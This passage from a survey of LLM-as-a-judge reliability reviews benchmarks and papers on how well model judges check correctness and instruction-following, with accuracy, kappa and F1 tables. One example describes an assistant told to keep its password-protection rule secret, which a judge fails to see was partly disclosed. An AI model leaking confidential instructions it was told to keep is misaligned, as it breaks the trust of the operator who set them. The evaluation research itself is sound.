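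The reasoning models did best. Raising o3-mini's effort from low to high added 20 points on reasoning but fewer than 5 on knowledge, presumably because thinking longer helps a model solve puzzles but doesn't supply facts it never learned.

These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones do much better. In spring 2026, *Reliability without Validity* reported JudgeBench kappas of 0.875 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.606 for GPT-5.4. If chance agreement is one half, these correspond to about 94% and 80% correct verdicts. GPT-5.4 might have scored higher with full reasoning. The scoring rules may also differ, so the comparison with the table is rough.

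Tan and colleagues also tested reward models, which are language models trained to give an answer a numerical score. One built on Llama-3.1-8B scored 62.3%, while the general-purpose Llama-3.1-8B scored 40.9% as a judge. They conclude that training can turn a weak model into a useful checker of a stronger one. But part of the gap may come from the scoring rule, which penalizes a judge if its verdict changes with the order of the answers. A reward model scores each answer separately, so the order can't affect its verdict.

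### A judge that cannot answer the question

Tan and colleagues tested whether checking an answer is easier than finding one, given that one of the two answers shown to the judge must be right. They had four models solve the JudgeBench questions themselves. GPT-4o solved 54.6% of the questions and judged 56.6% of the pairs correctly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 64.6% and judged 64.3% correctly. The models were better at judging than at solving in maths, where a false step is sometimes visible without a full solution. In coding they were worse at judging. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 88% of the coding problems but judged only 64% of the pairs correctly.

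*Rethinking LLMs as Verifiers* reports a similar result across several model families. The models were often less accurate at checking answers than at solving the same tasks, which included multiple-choice questions, programming and problems with several steps.

When two answers conflict, a judge has to determine which is right. A judge that can do this could probably have answered the question itself. Otherwise, it can rely only on signs such as confidence and detail, which a wrong answer can also have.

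JudgeBench also offers some evidence that a judge has particular trouble recognizing the kind of mistake it makes itself. When Tan and colleagues built 270 new pairs from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers, that model's score as a judge fell from 64.3% to 44.8%, while GPT-4o's fell only from 56.6% to 53.9%. This is partly a result of the method, which keeps only questions that the answering model gets right on some attempts and wrong on others.

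Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, tested the link between answering and judging more directly. Finance professionals wrote 160 questions with full worked answers, spending about an hour on each. One question asks how a two-year telephone lease starting in April 2023 affects a company's 2023 accounts. The company pays $3,000 at the start, then $9,000 at the end of March 2024 and again at the end of March 2025. The lease costs $21,000 in total, or $10,500 a year, so the nine months in 2023 cost $7,875. The company has paid only $3,000 of that and must record the other $4,875 as owed. A judge without some accounting knowledge could easily accept an answer that records only the $3,000.

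The researchers added 40 maths and reasoning questions from MT-Bench. Six models answered all 200 questions, three people graded each answer, and any error made the whole answer wrong. Five of the six models then served as judges. Since the same people had also graded each judge's own answers, Krumdick and colleagues could separate the questions a judge was able to answer from those it wasn't. The table gives Cohen's kappa between judge and experts on pairs with one correct and one incorrect answer:

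| Judge | Could it answer the question? | No reference | Its own answer as reference | Human-written reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Yes | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o | No | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Yes | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | No | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| Phi-4 | Yes | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Phi-4 | No | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.75 |

Without a reference, every judge did much worse on the questions it couldn't answer. On those questions Phi-4 did no better than chance.

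GPT-4o's low kappa on these questions probably came mostly from gaps in its knowledge, rather than from the answers being harder to grade. Adding a human-written reference to the prompt raised its kappa on the same answers from 0.30 to 0.83, as the last column shows.

The column for the judge's own answer is relevant to prompts like Arena-Hard's, which have the judge write an answer first. GPT-4o judged better with its own answer on questions it could answer, and worse on questions it couldn't. The effect was smaller and less consistent when the judges graded one answer at a time. Llama 3.3 70B improved from 0.13 to 0.23 on questions it couldn't answer, though the margins of error are wide.

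### Human-written and model-written references

A good reference can make up for a weaker judge. When grading single answers with human-written references, Qwen 2.5 7B had a kappa of about 0.55. Without references, GPT-4o had a kappa of 0.46 on questions it could answer and 0.16 on the rest.

Since writing references is slow, Krumdick and colleagues tested whether a model could write them. They tested all five judges with different kinds of reference, using only questions that experts said GPT-4o had answered correctly. The average kappa was 0.69 with human-written answers, 0.61 with GPT-4o's answers, 0.46 with no reference and 0.21 with human-written answers edited to be wrong. The margins of error on the first two figures overlap. Correctness therefore matters more than who wrote the reference, and experts could save time by checking model-written answers instead of writing their own.

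Anyone who gives a judge reference answers has to check them. MT-Bench comes with reference answers that GPT-4 wrote for its maths and reasoning questions, and Krumdick and colleagues found that 15 of the 40 were wrong or reached the right result by invalid reasoning. Zheng and colleagues tried to improve maths grading by giving the judge a solution that GPT-4 had written beforehand, but this can help only when the solution is right. A wrong reference is worse than none because it mostly leads the judge to reject correct answers.

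*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) measured a judge's balanced accuracy on 500 pairs, which is the average of its accuracy on correct answers and on incorrect ones. The judge scored 0.919 with a reference answer, 0.852 with relevant background knowledge instead, and 0.645 with neither. The reference helps partly because a correct answer repeats it, so the judge can simply compare the two. But even a correct reference can mislead a judge if the question has many good answers.

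The same paper then gave a judge a reference for each of 310 summaries, and the judge flagged more correct sentences as errors than it had without one. The evidence is weak, because the increase was statistically significant under only one of two scoring methods. A plausible explanation is that an accurate summary can differ from the reference in almost every sentence. The paper concludes that a reference helps when it gives the only acceptable answer and harms when it is one of many. By that rule, one good explanation of Venus would be a risky reference for grading others. A list of the facts that any explanation has to get right should be safer.

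### When the judge overrules the reference

A reference is useful only if the judge follows it. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested this by replacing correct references with false ones. If the correct answer was the goalkeeper Gianluigi Buffon, the false reference might be either another goalkeeper, such as Jens Lehmann, or a random name from the same dataset. The team also wrote two candidate answers, one matching the original reference and one matching the false one. The judge only had to decide whether a candidate agreed with the reference in the prompt, even if that reference was false.

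On school science questions with random replacements, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, and Llama 3.3 70B's from 96.0% to 36.2%. A judge that rejected every answer would score 50%, because half of the candidates match the reference. A judge that ignored the reference and relied on its own knowledge would score close to zero, because it would reject the answer that matches the false reference and accept the one that contradicts it. Llama scored below 50%, so it must sometimes have accepted an answer the reference ruled out.

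Further tests suggest that the cause is a conflict with what the judge already believes:

- When the replacement was an answer the judge itself had given to the question, accuracy hardly fell.
- It fell more when the new reference named a famous person than when it named an obscure one.
- It also fell more on facts that never change than on facts that change quickly.

Stronger instructions to follow the reference helped GPT-4o only partly. On the science questions with random replacements, they reduced the drop from 49 points to 34. Asking it to reason step by step increased the drop to 66 points, but reduced it when the replacements were more plausible.

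GPT-5 did much better in Lee and colleagues' tests, losing at most 2.8 points on any dataset, although they describe the problem as persisting in strong models. Built-in reasoning also helped Qwen-3-30B, which lost 49 points on the science questions without it and 14 with it. GPT-5 is no longer a recent model, so this failure may now be mainly a risk with older or cheaper judges.

Overruling a reference is a fault only when the reference is right. Krumdick and colleagues saw judges reject a deliberately wrong reference and grade the answer correctly, which would have been useful with MT-Bench's faulty references. Overruling is most dangerous when the reference contains something the judge can't know, such as last week's election result or a shop's delivery times. The smaller drop on fast-changing facts is reassuring, because judges seem to defer more readily where their knowledge is likely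 to be out of date.

A milder version of the same behaviour may explain an odd result in *SLMJury* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026). The paper tested 16 small models, with at most 14 billion parameters, as judges, giving each one a question, the correct answer and another model's solution. The best judge, Phi-4, was right 89.6% of the time. The top judges scored 92–97% on maths but only 76–80% on HellaSwag, where the task is to choose the most sensible continuation of a description. The judges had the correct option in the prompt and only had to compare it with the solution's choice, so common sense should hardly have mattered. They may have been partly solving the question themselves.

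### Accepting wrong answers and rejecting right ones

An overall score doesn't show whether a judge's mistakes are mostly wrong answers it accepts or right answers it rejects. The judges in *SLMJury*, for example, graded solutions from two models that had solved 95.5% and 82.5% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of school maths questions. A judge that accepted every solution would have been right about 89% of the time on that set.

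When researchers count wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected answers separately, they often find that judges accept too many wrong answers. *Rethinking LLMs as Verifiers* reports that models accept correct solutions more reliably than they reject incorrect ones. Krumdick and colleagues found that judges wrongly accepted their own answers more often than other models' answers, and the difference was especially large when the judges had no reference answer or only one they had written themselves.

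*Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) describes a similar pattern in scores. Twelve judges rated answers to 5,000 prompts one at a time and without references, and the ratings clustered near the top of the scale. According to the paper, this happens because most answers look strong when the judge has nothing to compare them with. The wrong answer to the channel problem would also look strong to a judge that didn't redo the calculation.

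A judge can also be too strict. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) compared a judge with human raters on GPT-4o's answers to questions about statutes, with these results in percent of all answers:

| | Raters said correct | Raters said incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Judge said correct | 61.2 | 0.9 |
| Judge said incorrect | 10.8 | 27.1 |

The judge rejected 15% of the answers that the raters accepted (10.8/72.0) and accepted 3% of those they rejected (0.9/28.0). Its pass rate would have been 62%, compared with the raters' 72%. Some of the answers it rejected were consistent with the facts but not specific enough. The human raters accepted these, although a lawyer who needed the missing detail might have rejected them.

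The direction of the error therefore isn't a fixed property of model judges.

### Looking things up, or declining to judge

If missing knowledge is the problem, the judge could look things up, or give no verdict when it isn't sure. Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, combine the two:

1. The judge decides whether an answer is true or false from its own knowledge. A program reads the probability p that the judge assigned to "true" and computes the uncertainty, −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p). This is highest at p = 0.5 and falls towards zero as p approaches 0 or 1.
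2. If the uncertainty is below a threshold, the program accepts the verdict.
3. Otherwise the program searches the web for the question, adds the top three results to the prompt and has the judge decide again.
4. If the uncertainty is now below a second threshold, the program accepts the new verdict. If not, the judge abstains and the answer goes to a person.

The thresholds come from a calibration set of answers whose correctness is known. The user chooses a maximum error rate, say 15%, and the program looks for the pair of thresholds that accepts the most verdicts while keeping the error rate among them below that maximum. To allow for chance variation in the calibration set, the program compares the maximum with an upper confidence limit on the error rate instead of the observed rate. If 20 of 200 accepted verdicts are wrong, the observed rate is 10% but the 95% upper limit is about 14%,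 so these thresholds would meet a maximum of 15% but not one of 12%.

The team tested four small judges, with 4 to 14 billion parameters, on four sets of trivia and general knowledge questions. Without search, the judges were right 44–78% of the time, depending on the judge, the questions and the model that had written the answers. With search, they were right 68–88% of the time. Qwen3-8B improved the most, from 44% to 88% on one set of questions.

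With a permitted error rate of 20%, search also let the judges give far more verdicts. In one setting, Qwen3-8B could give a verdict on 7% of answers without search and 82% with it. In every setting, the average error rate among accepted verdicts stayed at or below the chosen limit. The thresholds still worked when the team repeated the searches for two of the question sets three months later, although many of the web pages had changed.

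Even with retrieval, the judge got 12–32% of verdicts wrong when it wasn't allowed to abstain. Fetching nine results instead of three didn't help, and in 14–29% of cases the search made the judge less certain. Some of these errors may be mistakes in the labels, since another small model, Qwen2.5-7B, decided whether each answer matched the dataset's answer.

Under a strict error limit of 5%, the judges also abstained on most answers. None gave a verdict on more than 21% of them in any setting, and most gave almost no verdicts. The scheme can hold the error rate down, but with judges this small it leaves people to judge nearly all the answers. Stronger judges would presumably abstain less, though the study didn't test any.

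The guarantee covers the average over all accepted verdicts, and the remaining errors are by design ones the judge was confident about. A verdict based on a widespread misconception could pass the first threshold without any search. The guarantee also holds only for the judge and answering model used in calibration, so a team must recalibrate whenever it changes either. The proof strictly applies only to a pair of thresholds fixed in advance, but the program tries many pairs. Badshah and colleagues offer a more cautious version that corrects for this.

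### Asking a more exact question

Sometimes a judge fails because it checks only whether an answer is correct. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) studies explanations of why requests were denied under rules for computer access and US public benefits. In one case, a family applying for public housing has assets over the $100,000 limit and owns a suitable home, and either fact is enough for a denial. Gemma-4-12B explains that the assets are too high. This is true, but if the family reduces its assets and applies again, it will be denied again because of the home.

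The rules are precise enough for a program to compute whether changing the facts an explanation cites could reverse the decision, which provides an objective answer to test judges against. One weak point is that another model, Qwen3-14B, had to extract the cited facts from each explanation. A human check of 200 explanations gave the same result in 95% of cases.

Three judges each rated 2,800 explanations from 20 models. They gave scores from 1 to 5 for whether the reasons were true, whether changing exactly the facts named would get the request approved, and how good the explanation was overall. Arunkumar V measured how well each rating separated useful explanations from useless ones using the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen useful explanation gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen useless one, with ties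 counting as half. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

Suppose three useful explanations get ratings of 5, 4 and 4, and two useless ones get 4 and 2. There are six ways to pair a useful explanation with a useless one. The useful one has the higher rating in four pairs and the same rating in two, so the AUROC is (4 + 2 × 0.5)/6, or about 0.83.

| Judge | Are the reasons true? | Would acting on it work? | Overall quality |
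|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.62 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.57 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.84 |

The judges' ratings for truth barely distinguished the two groups, and 84–89% of the explanations received a 4 or 5. This was partly correct, because a true reason can still be useless to the person who receives it. But the judges also assessed truth poorly, since their ratings were close to chance (AUROC 0.54–0.56) at identifying explanations that cited a reason the rules had actually applied.

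The gain from the more exact question is smaller than it looks in the first two columns, because a plain rating of quality did almost as well. The quality rating did so well partly because its question came right after the one about acting on the explanation in the prompt. When GPT-6 Luna answered one question per call on 700 explanations, the AUROC was 0.97 for the exact question and 0.89 for quality. Even when asked alone, the vague question about quality worked far better than the one about truth.

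An AUROC of 0.97 describes how well the ratings rank the explanations, not the percentage of verdicts that would be right. A team that wants to pass or fail explanations still has to choose a cut-off. If a judge gives useless explanations a 4 and useful ones a 5, the ranking is perfect, but a pass mark of 4 passes them all.

Qwen3.8-27B did worse when asked the exact question than when asked about quality. To answer the exact question, a judge has to apply the rules and find every independent reason for the denial, so asking it helps little if the judge can't do this. Qwen3.8-27B's verdicts would look as definite as GPT-6 Luna's, and only the program's exact results showed which judge to trust.

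## Requirement-by-requirement tests: does the judge check what the user asked for?

An accurate answer can still break the user's instructions. If someone asks for at most 60 words, a judge that checks only facts will pass a correct reply of 90 words. JudgeBench contains few failures of this kind because the two answers in each pair differ mainly in correctness. Other tests target these failures directly. Early ones had judges compare whole answers, and more recent ones have them check one requirement at a time.

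### A polished answer to the wrong request

Zeng, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following*, introduced an early test of this ability called LLMBar. In each of its 419 pairs, one answer does what the instruction asks and the other doesn't. A hundred pairs come from existing collections of human preferences, which the team filtered and edited until one answer was objectively better. The other 319 are traps, in which the wrong answer usually looks better. The researchers built the largest group of traps like this:

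1. They took an instruction and searched the same dataset for a similar one that asked for something different.
2. A weak model, LLaMA-7B, answered the original instruction.
3. For the wrong answer, they took an existing answer to the similar instruction, written by a stronger model or a person.
4. Four judges based on ChatGPT compared the two answers in both orders. The researchers dropped the pair if most of the eight verdicts were right.
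5. They checked the remaining pairs by hand.

Two researchers who hadn't seen the labels agreed with each other on 57 of 60 traps. GPT-4 with a plain prompt was right on 73.1% of the traps, while judges based on ChatGPT and LLaMA-2-70B scored near or below 50%, the rate expected from guessing. The method is biased against ChatGPT because the researchers deliberately kept the pairs it had judged wrongly.

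GPT-4's accuracy rose to 80.8% when the prompt included a few general rules, such as putting honest execution of the instruction first. It reached 82.8% when GPT-4 also wrote its own answer and a list of what a good answer to that particular instruction needed. But asking for reasoning before the verdict, with the same rules in the prompt, lowered accuracy from 80.8% to 76.6%. Zeng and colleagues noticed that the reasoning often favoured the more polished answer.

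An answer to the wrong request breaks nearly all of the user's requirements, but assistants more often break only one or two. A pairwise verdict reveals little about how the judge handles such cases, because the judge may prefer the right answer for its tone without noticing the requirement that the other answer breaks. If each answer breaks a different requirement, there may be no right verdict. Developers who have the judge check a list of criteria also need to know how often its verdicts on individual criteria are right.

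### High scores that hide missed violations

*IF-RewardBench* (Wen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) uses 842 instructions, averaging just over five requirements each. Of these, 393 are single requests, 202 are conversations with several turns, and 247 include a system prompt that the assistant must obey. Sixteen models wrote 6,011 answers. The answers to each instruction all came from one model, so that they would differ little in style.

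Two people labelled each requirement in each answer as met or violated, except where an existing program could do so. A third person made spot checks. Cohen's kappa was 0.67 for the first labels and 0.87 in a later cross-check. The answers met 74.6% of the requirements.

With so many requirements met, plain accuracy would flatter a judge that rarely finds fault. Wen and colleagues therefore report two F1 scores, one for met requirements and one for violations. F1 combines two rates. For violations, precision is the share of the judge's reported violations that are real, and recall is the share of real violations that the judge reports:

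F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A judge that always answers "met" would have a precision of 0.746 on met requirements, because 74.6% of its verdicts would be right, and a recall of 1. Its F1 on met requirements would be 2 × 0.746 / 1.746, or about 0.85. Its F1 on violations would be 0, because it would never find one.

| Judge | F1, met | F1, violated | Ranking (tau) |
|---|---|---|---|
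| People | 0.923 | 0.744 | 0.755 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 0.909 | 0.681 | 0.609 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.887 | 0.610 | 0.525 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.882 | 0.496 | 0.395 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.845 | 0.335 | 0.238 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.801 | 0.151 | 0.094 |
| Always "met" | about 0.85 | 0 | none |

Llama-3.3-70B scores only eight points below people in the first column, but a program that always prints "met" would do about as well, so that column alone doesn't show that Llama is a decent judge. (Wen and colleagues calculate F1 for each example and average the results, so the program's score would be slightly lower than 0.85.) The judges differ much more on violations.

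As a rough illustration, if these scores all came from one pool of 1,000 requirements, 254 of them violated, Gemini-3-Pro would have caught about 151 violations and Llama-3.3-70B about 63. Llama would also have reported about 61 violations that weren't there, nearly half of all those it reported. People who had no part in making the labels would have caught about 172, and their misses suggest that many of the violations are subtle or debatable.

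The last column uses Kendall's tau to show how well each judge ranked several answers to the same instruction. Tau is 1 if the judge's order matches the order from the labels, 0 if the two are unrelated, and −1 if they are reversed. A judge that misses violations gives the same score to answers of different quality, which is a problem for training and for best-of-n selection. On 300 new requests, the judges with higher scores on this test also tended to pick better answers out of eight.

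Judges do much better when the violations are deliberate. In *SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026), two strong models wrote pairs of answers to the same task, with one answer meant to meet a requirement and the other meant to break it. Four judges, including GPT-oss-120B and GLM-4.7, caught at least 98% of the violations and correctly passed 85–91% of the other answers. This is the reverse of the pattern in IF-RewardBench. A model told to break a rule probably does so conspicuously, while one that tries to follow it may fail only narrowly. Canaverde and colleagues also removed subjective requirements, on which judges often disagree. They checked only some of the answers by hand, so some that the judges seemed to fail wrongly may really have broken the rule.

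### One requirement per call

Pan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *RUBRICEVAL*, concentrated on requirements that judges find difficult. People had written or checked all the requirements, but models supplied most of the labels:

1. Four judges, among them GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, graded each answer against its full list of requirements in one call. The team discarded every requirement on which all four agreed.
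2. The same judges graded the disputed requirements again, one at a time and with a rationale. If all four now agreed, their verdict became the label and the item joined the easy subset, which has 2,034 items.
3. If they still disagreed, two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, read their rationales and decided. When these two agreed, the item joined the hard subset, which has 1,452 items. The team dropped the rest.

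These are some of the scores on the hard subset, measured as balanced accuracy over met and violated requirements. A judge that always answers "met" would therefore score 50%.

| Judge | Balanced accuracy, hard subset |
|---|---|
| o3 | 84.8% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 83.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 73.6% |
| GPT-5.1 | 72.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 63.1% |
| GPT-4o | 56.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 55.7% |

The benchmark's labels limit what these scores can show. Two people labelled a sample of 160 items and settled their differences, and their final labels matched the benchmark's 85% of the time (kappa 0.70). A judge that always agreed with them would score only about 85%, which is what o3 scored. A score above that may mean only that the judge repeats the benchmark's mistakes.

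The top-ranked judge, o3, also helped make the labels. Every hard label is a verdict o3 gave after reading the other judges' rationales, so it would have an advantage even if its verdicts were often wrong. It may still be a good judge, since it was the best single model on a separate set of disputed items with human labels, where it was right 79.9% of the time. DeepSeek-R1 had the same role in making the labels and scored 11 points lower, so the advantage can't fully explain o3's lead.

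GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 have the opposite problem, because they were among the four original judges and the hard subset includes only items on which those judges disagreed. At least one of the four was wrong on each item, so their average accuracy on the subset could hardly exceed 75%, however good they were on ordinary requirements. GPT-4o wasn't one of the four, so its low score is better evidence of weakness.

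Pan and colleagues then tested two changes to the prompt on a sample from both subsets. The figures are again balanced accuracy:

| Set-up | GPT-4.1 | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Whole list, verdicts only | 63.4% | 61.0% |
| Whole list, reasoning first | 70.4% | 69.9% |
| One requirement per call, verdict only | 75.5% | 69.0% |
| One requirement per call, reasoning first | 82.2% | 77.4% |

Both changes helped both judges. But the benchmark favours grading one requirement per call, because its easy subset consists of items on which the labelling models disagreed when they graded the whole list and agreed when they graded one requirement at a time. GPT-4.1 was one of those models, so its best result partly measures agreement with its own earlier verdicts. Qwen2.5-32B was not used for labelling and still gained about 16 points from the two changes together. The benefit is probably real but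 smaller than the table shows.

*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) compared judges' verdicts with human labels on 2,458 criteria for long research reports and the complete logs of coding agents. Putting several criteria into one call made little difference to accuracy on the reports. On the logs, which were about seven times as long, every judge lost accuracy once a call contained four or five criteria, often by more than ten points. A developer could therefore save money by grouping criteria for shorter answers and check them separately for longer ones.

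The gain from reasoning seems to contradict LLMBar, where reasoning made GPT-4 less accurate. The type of question may explain the difference. A judge asked "Which answer is better?" can drift towards tone and polish in its rationale, but it can settle "Does this answer have at most 60 words?" by counting. The models also differ, so this is only one possible explanation.

Better prompts also bring different judges' scores closer together. Pan and colleagues had three judges grade the same model's answers on another benchmark. When the judges checked the whole list of requirements at once without reasoning first, GPT-5.1 gave the model 55% and GPT-4o gave it 80%. When they checked one requirement per call and reasoned first, the scores ranged from 62% to 74%. That 12-point range is still larger than many of the reported benchmark differences between models.

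The best judges have since come close to people on this kind of task. In tests by Peng and colleagues, Gemini-3.1 Pro Preview had a balanced accuracy of 94.7% on the reports, and the human annotators 94.5%. On the coding logs, GPT-5.4 reached 89.4% and the annotators 90.5%. The researchers had removed about 6% of the original criteria as ambiguous or impossible to verify, so the tests included few of the cases on which careful people disagree.

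One of their examples shows how a verdict can look sound but overlook a requirement. An assistant had secret instructions never to reveal passwords or keys and never to mention this rule. When a user asked for a key, the assistant refused but mentioned the rule. The judge was asked whether the assistant had kept its instructions secret, and it answered yes because the assistant had refused to reveal the key. The refusal was correct, but the assistant had revealed part of its instructions by mentioning the rule.

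Running the same judge several times and taking a majority vote helped a little, mostly within the first three to five votes. Voting removes random errors but can't correct a mistake the judge makes every time. Combining different judges may help more, because the errors of Gemini-3.1 Pro Preview, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 overlapped on average by only 16% on the reports and 21% on the logs.

### Verdicts that change with the wording

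A judge that really checks a requirement should give the same verdict when someone rewords the prompt or the answer without changing its content. *MCJudgeBench* (Lee, Koh and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 141 instructions and 653 requirements, which people labelled as met, partly met or violated. One instruction is to write two sentences without the letter "e", but the answer includes the phrase "hops near a lone tree", in which three words contain it.

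The judges graded the original answers and then faced three kinds of repetition:

- five identical runs at a temperature of 1, which lets the model's output vary
- reformatted or reordered versions of the judge's prompt
- reworded or rearranged versions of the answer, which people had checked to make sure that every label still applied

The table shows accuracy on the original answers and macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the three labels. The change rate for identical runs is the share of run pairs with different verdicts. For rewordings, it is the share of verdicts that differed from the original verdict.

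| Judge | Accuracy | Macro-F1 | Changed, identical runs | Changed, new prompt | Changed, new answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, reasoning | 82.8% | 0.637 | 2.5% | 6.2% | 4.0% |
| GPT-5.2, reasoning | 80.9% | 0.616 | 7.4% | 8.6% | 7.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, reasoning | 85.8% | 0.598 | 3.3% | 2.9% | 4.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, no reasoning | 82.2% | 0.585 | 1.6% | 5.7% | 4.5% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, no reasoning | 85.3% | 0.529 | 12.8% | 6.3% | 3.6% |

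The accuracy column is nearly useless for choosing a judge. The answers met 555 of the 653 requirements, so a program that always printed "met" would be right 85% of the time, more often than all but two of these judges. It would also never change its verdict, but its macro-F1 would be only 0.31 because its F1 would be zero on two of the three labels.

The same problem affects simpler validation studies. *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (2026) reports agreement of 0.82 between GPT-4o-mini and human annotators on individual requirements. Whether that is good depends on how many of the requirements the answers met.

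The judges had the most trouble with partly met requirements, which they usually counted as met. For example, if a user asks for three examples with a source for each, an answer might give three examples but only two sources, and a lenient judge would pass it. A yes-or-no label can't record that the requirement was partly met. But the test included only 33 partly met requirements, so a few verdicts can change macro-F1 noticeably.

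Between 3% and 9% of the verdicts in the table changed after rewording, but not all of these changes are due to the wording. The rewording tests used a temperature of zero, and Yorke found that GPT-4.1's verdicts on close pairs often changed even between identical runs at that setting. Lee, Koh and colleagues found that changes from right to wrong and from wrong to right were often roughly equal in number. Small changes in wording therefore seem to act mostly as noise on borderline cases.

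Reasoning improved macro-F1 for every judge that the team tested with and without it, but it didn't always make the verdicts more stable. With reasoning, Claude Haiku 4.5's macro-F1 rose only from 0.585 to 0.603, while the rate of disagreement between identical runs rose from 1.6% to 7.4%.

### Showing the judge only the relevant text

A judge may overlook a violation because it never finds the relevant passage. *LIFT* (Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues, 2026) tested this with documents in which each requirement applies to one section. For instance, the second section might have to compare two kinds of blood vessel in a table. When grading each requirement, the judge saw either the full request and the whole document, or a short description of the section's task and only the text that the requirement governed.

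The test used 305 requirements with human labels, of which the answers met 227 and violated 78. Macro-F1 here is the average of the F1 scores for met and violated requirements.

| Judge and text shown | Violations caught, of 78 | Met requirements rejected, of 227 | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B, whole document | 10 | 3 | 0.541 |
| Gemma-4-31B, relevant text | 33 | 6 | 0.730 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, whole document | 4 | 22 | 0.444 |
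| Qwen2.5-32B, relevant text | 49 | 96 | 0.558 |

Macro-F1 rose by 19 points for Gemma and 11 for Qwen. With the whole document, both judges accepted almost everything. Qwen's macro-F1 of 0.444 was barely above the 0.43 a judge would get by always answering "met".

The same rise in macro-F1 can come from very different changes in a judge's verdicts. Gemma caught three times as many violations and wrongly rejected only three more answers. Qwen caught 12 times as many but also rejected 96 good answers, so its accuracy fell from 69% to 59%. A developer who used Qwen to filter training data would throw away many good examples. The sample probably exaggerates this problem, because the researchers chose the items partly by this same Qwen judge's verdicts, and it had rejected nearly half of the items they chose.

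Goldstein and colleagues' results don't fully support their conclusion that a judge with a long document has more trouble finding the right passage than judging it. Finding the passage was part of the problem, but even when Gemma had only the relevant text, it missed 45 of the 78 violations, accepting passages that people rejected.

There are two other reasons for caution. The human annotators saw the same short text that the judge saw in the second set-up, which may have made the judge more likely to agree with them. The first set-up also included the complete request, with its other requirements, so the experiment doesn't show whether the judge benefited from a shorter answer or a shorter request.

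### The hardest requirements

Judges in IF-RewardBench did best on requirements about numbers and format, such as "at most five bullet points". They did worst on style and on what Wen and colleagues call "situation", such as whether a reply suits the role or social setting the user described. The gap between judges and people was also largest on these requirements. Wen and colleagues suggest that a yes-or-no verdict may be too crude for them, since a reply can be somewhat too formal.

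Some judges can do poorly even on objective requirements. In the tests by Pan and colleagues, GPT-4o was right on only 61% of requirements about the order of items, such as sorting a list by date, while gpt-oss-120b was right on 95%. All four judges in that comparison had difficulty checking format. Code can often check order and format without error, so it makes sense to use a model only for the requirements that code can't check.

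To check a conditional requirement, a judge must first decide whether it applies. Suppose a company tells its assistant to answer refund requests formally and all other messages casually. The judge has to decide whether a message is a refund request before it can check the tone. It can overlook a requirement that applies or enforce one that doesn't. Both IF-RewardBench and RubricEval found that most judges did worse on instructions with such conditions, or with chains of steps that depend on one another.

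Requirements from an earlier turn or a system prompt are difficult for a different reason, as a comparison by Wen and colleagues shows. They had the judges rank answers in two ways. In one, the judge received a list of the requirements and checked each of them. In the other, it compared the answers in pairs without a list. The figures are Kendall's tau, with the list first:

| Judge | Single request | Several turns | System prompt |
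|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0.56 / 0.59 | 0.60 / 0.46 | 0.56 / 0.49 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.52 / 0.52 | 0.51 / 0.44 | 0.52 / 0.41 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.36 / 0.40 | 0.41 / 0.26 | 0.42 / 0.21 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.20 / 0.10 | 0.21 / 0.13 | 0.30 / −0.06 |

For single requests, the list didn't help the three stronger judges. For conversations and system prompts it helped all four, and it doubled DeepSeek-V3.2's score on system prompts. The judges could often verify an earlier requirement when the list included it, but they didn't reliably look for it themselves. This also explains why the judges in RubricEval, which always received the requirement in writing, did better on multi-turn conversations than on most other cases. The comparison is imperfect because the judges scored single answers with the list but compared pairs without it.

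Two requirements can conflict, as when a system prompt requires English and the user asks for French. In that case, the rules of IF-RewardBench give priority to the system prompt. Wen and colleagues traced an unexpected drop in scores on short conversations to judges that got this priority wrong. A list of requirements solves this problem only if it also states which requirement takes priority.

### When the checklist misreads the request

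Nearly all of these tests give the judge a good list of requirements. People wrote, checked or corrected the requirements in IF-RewardBench and RubricEval, and Peng and colleagues removed unclear ones from their own test. In daily use, a model often writes the list from the user's request, and no one reviews it.

Suppose a user writes, "Shorten my email but leave the refund paragraph as it is." A model turns this into two questions for a judge: is the email shorter, and does it mention the refund? The assistant then returns a shorter email in which the refund has changed from $80 to $50. A judge that answers both questions correctly will pass this email, because the model that wrote the questions left out the requirement to keep the paragraph unchanged.

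A list of requirements can omit truth in the same way. A list for the Venus request might require at most 60 words, simple language and a reason why Venus is hotter. A shortened version of Answer B would meet all three conditions and still tell the child that Venus is nearer the Sun.

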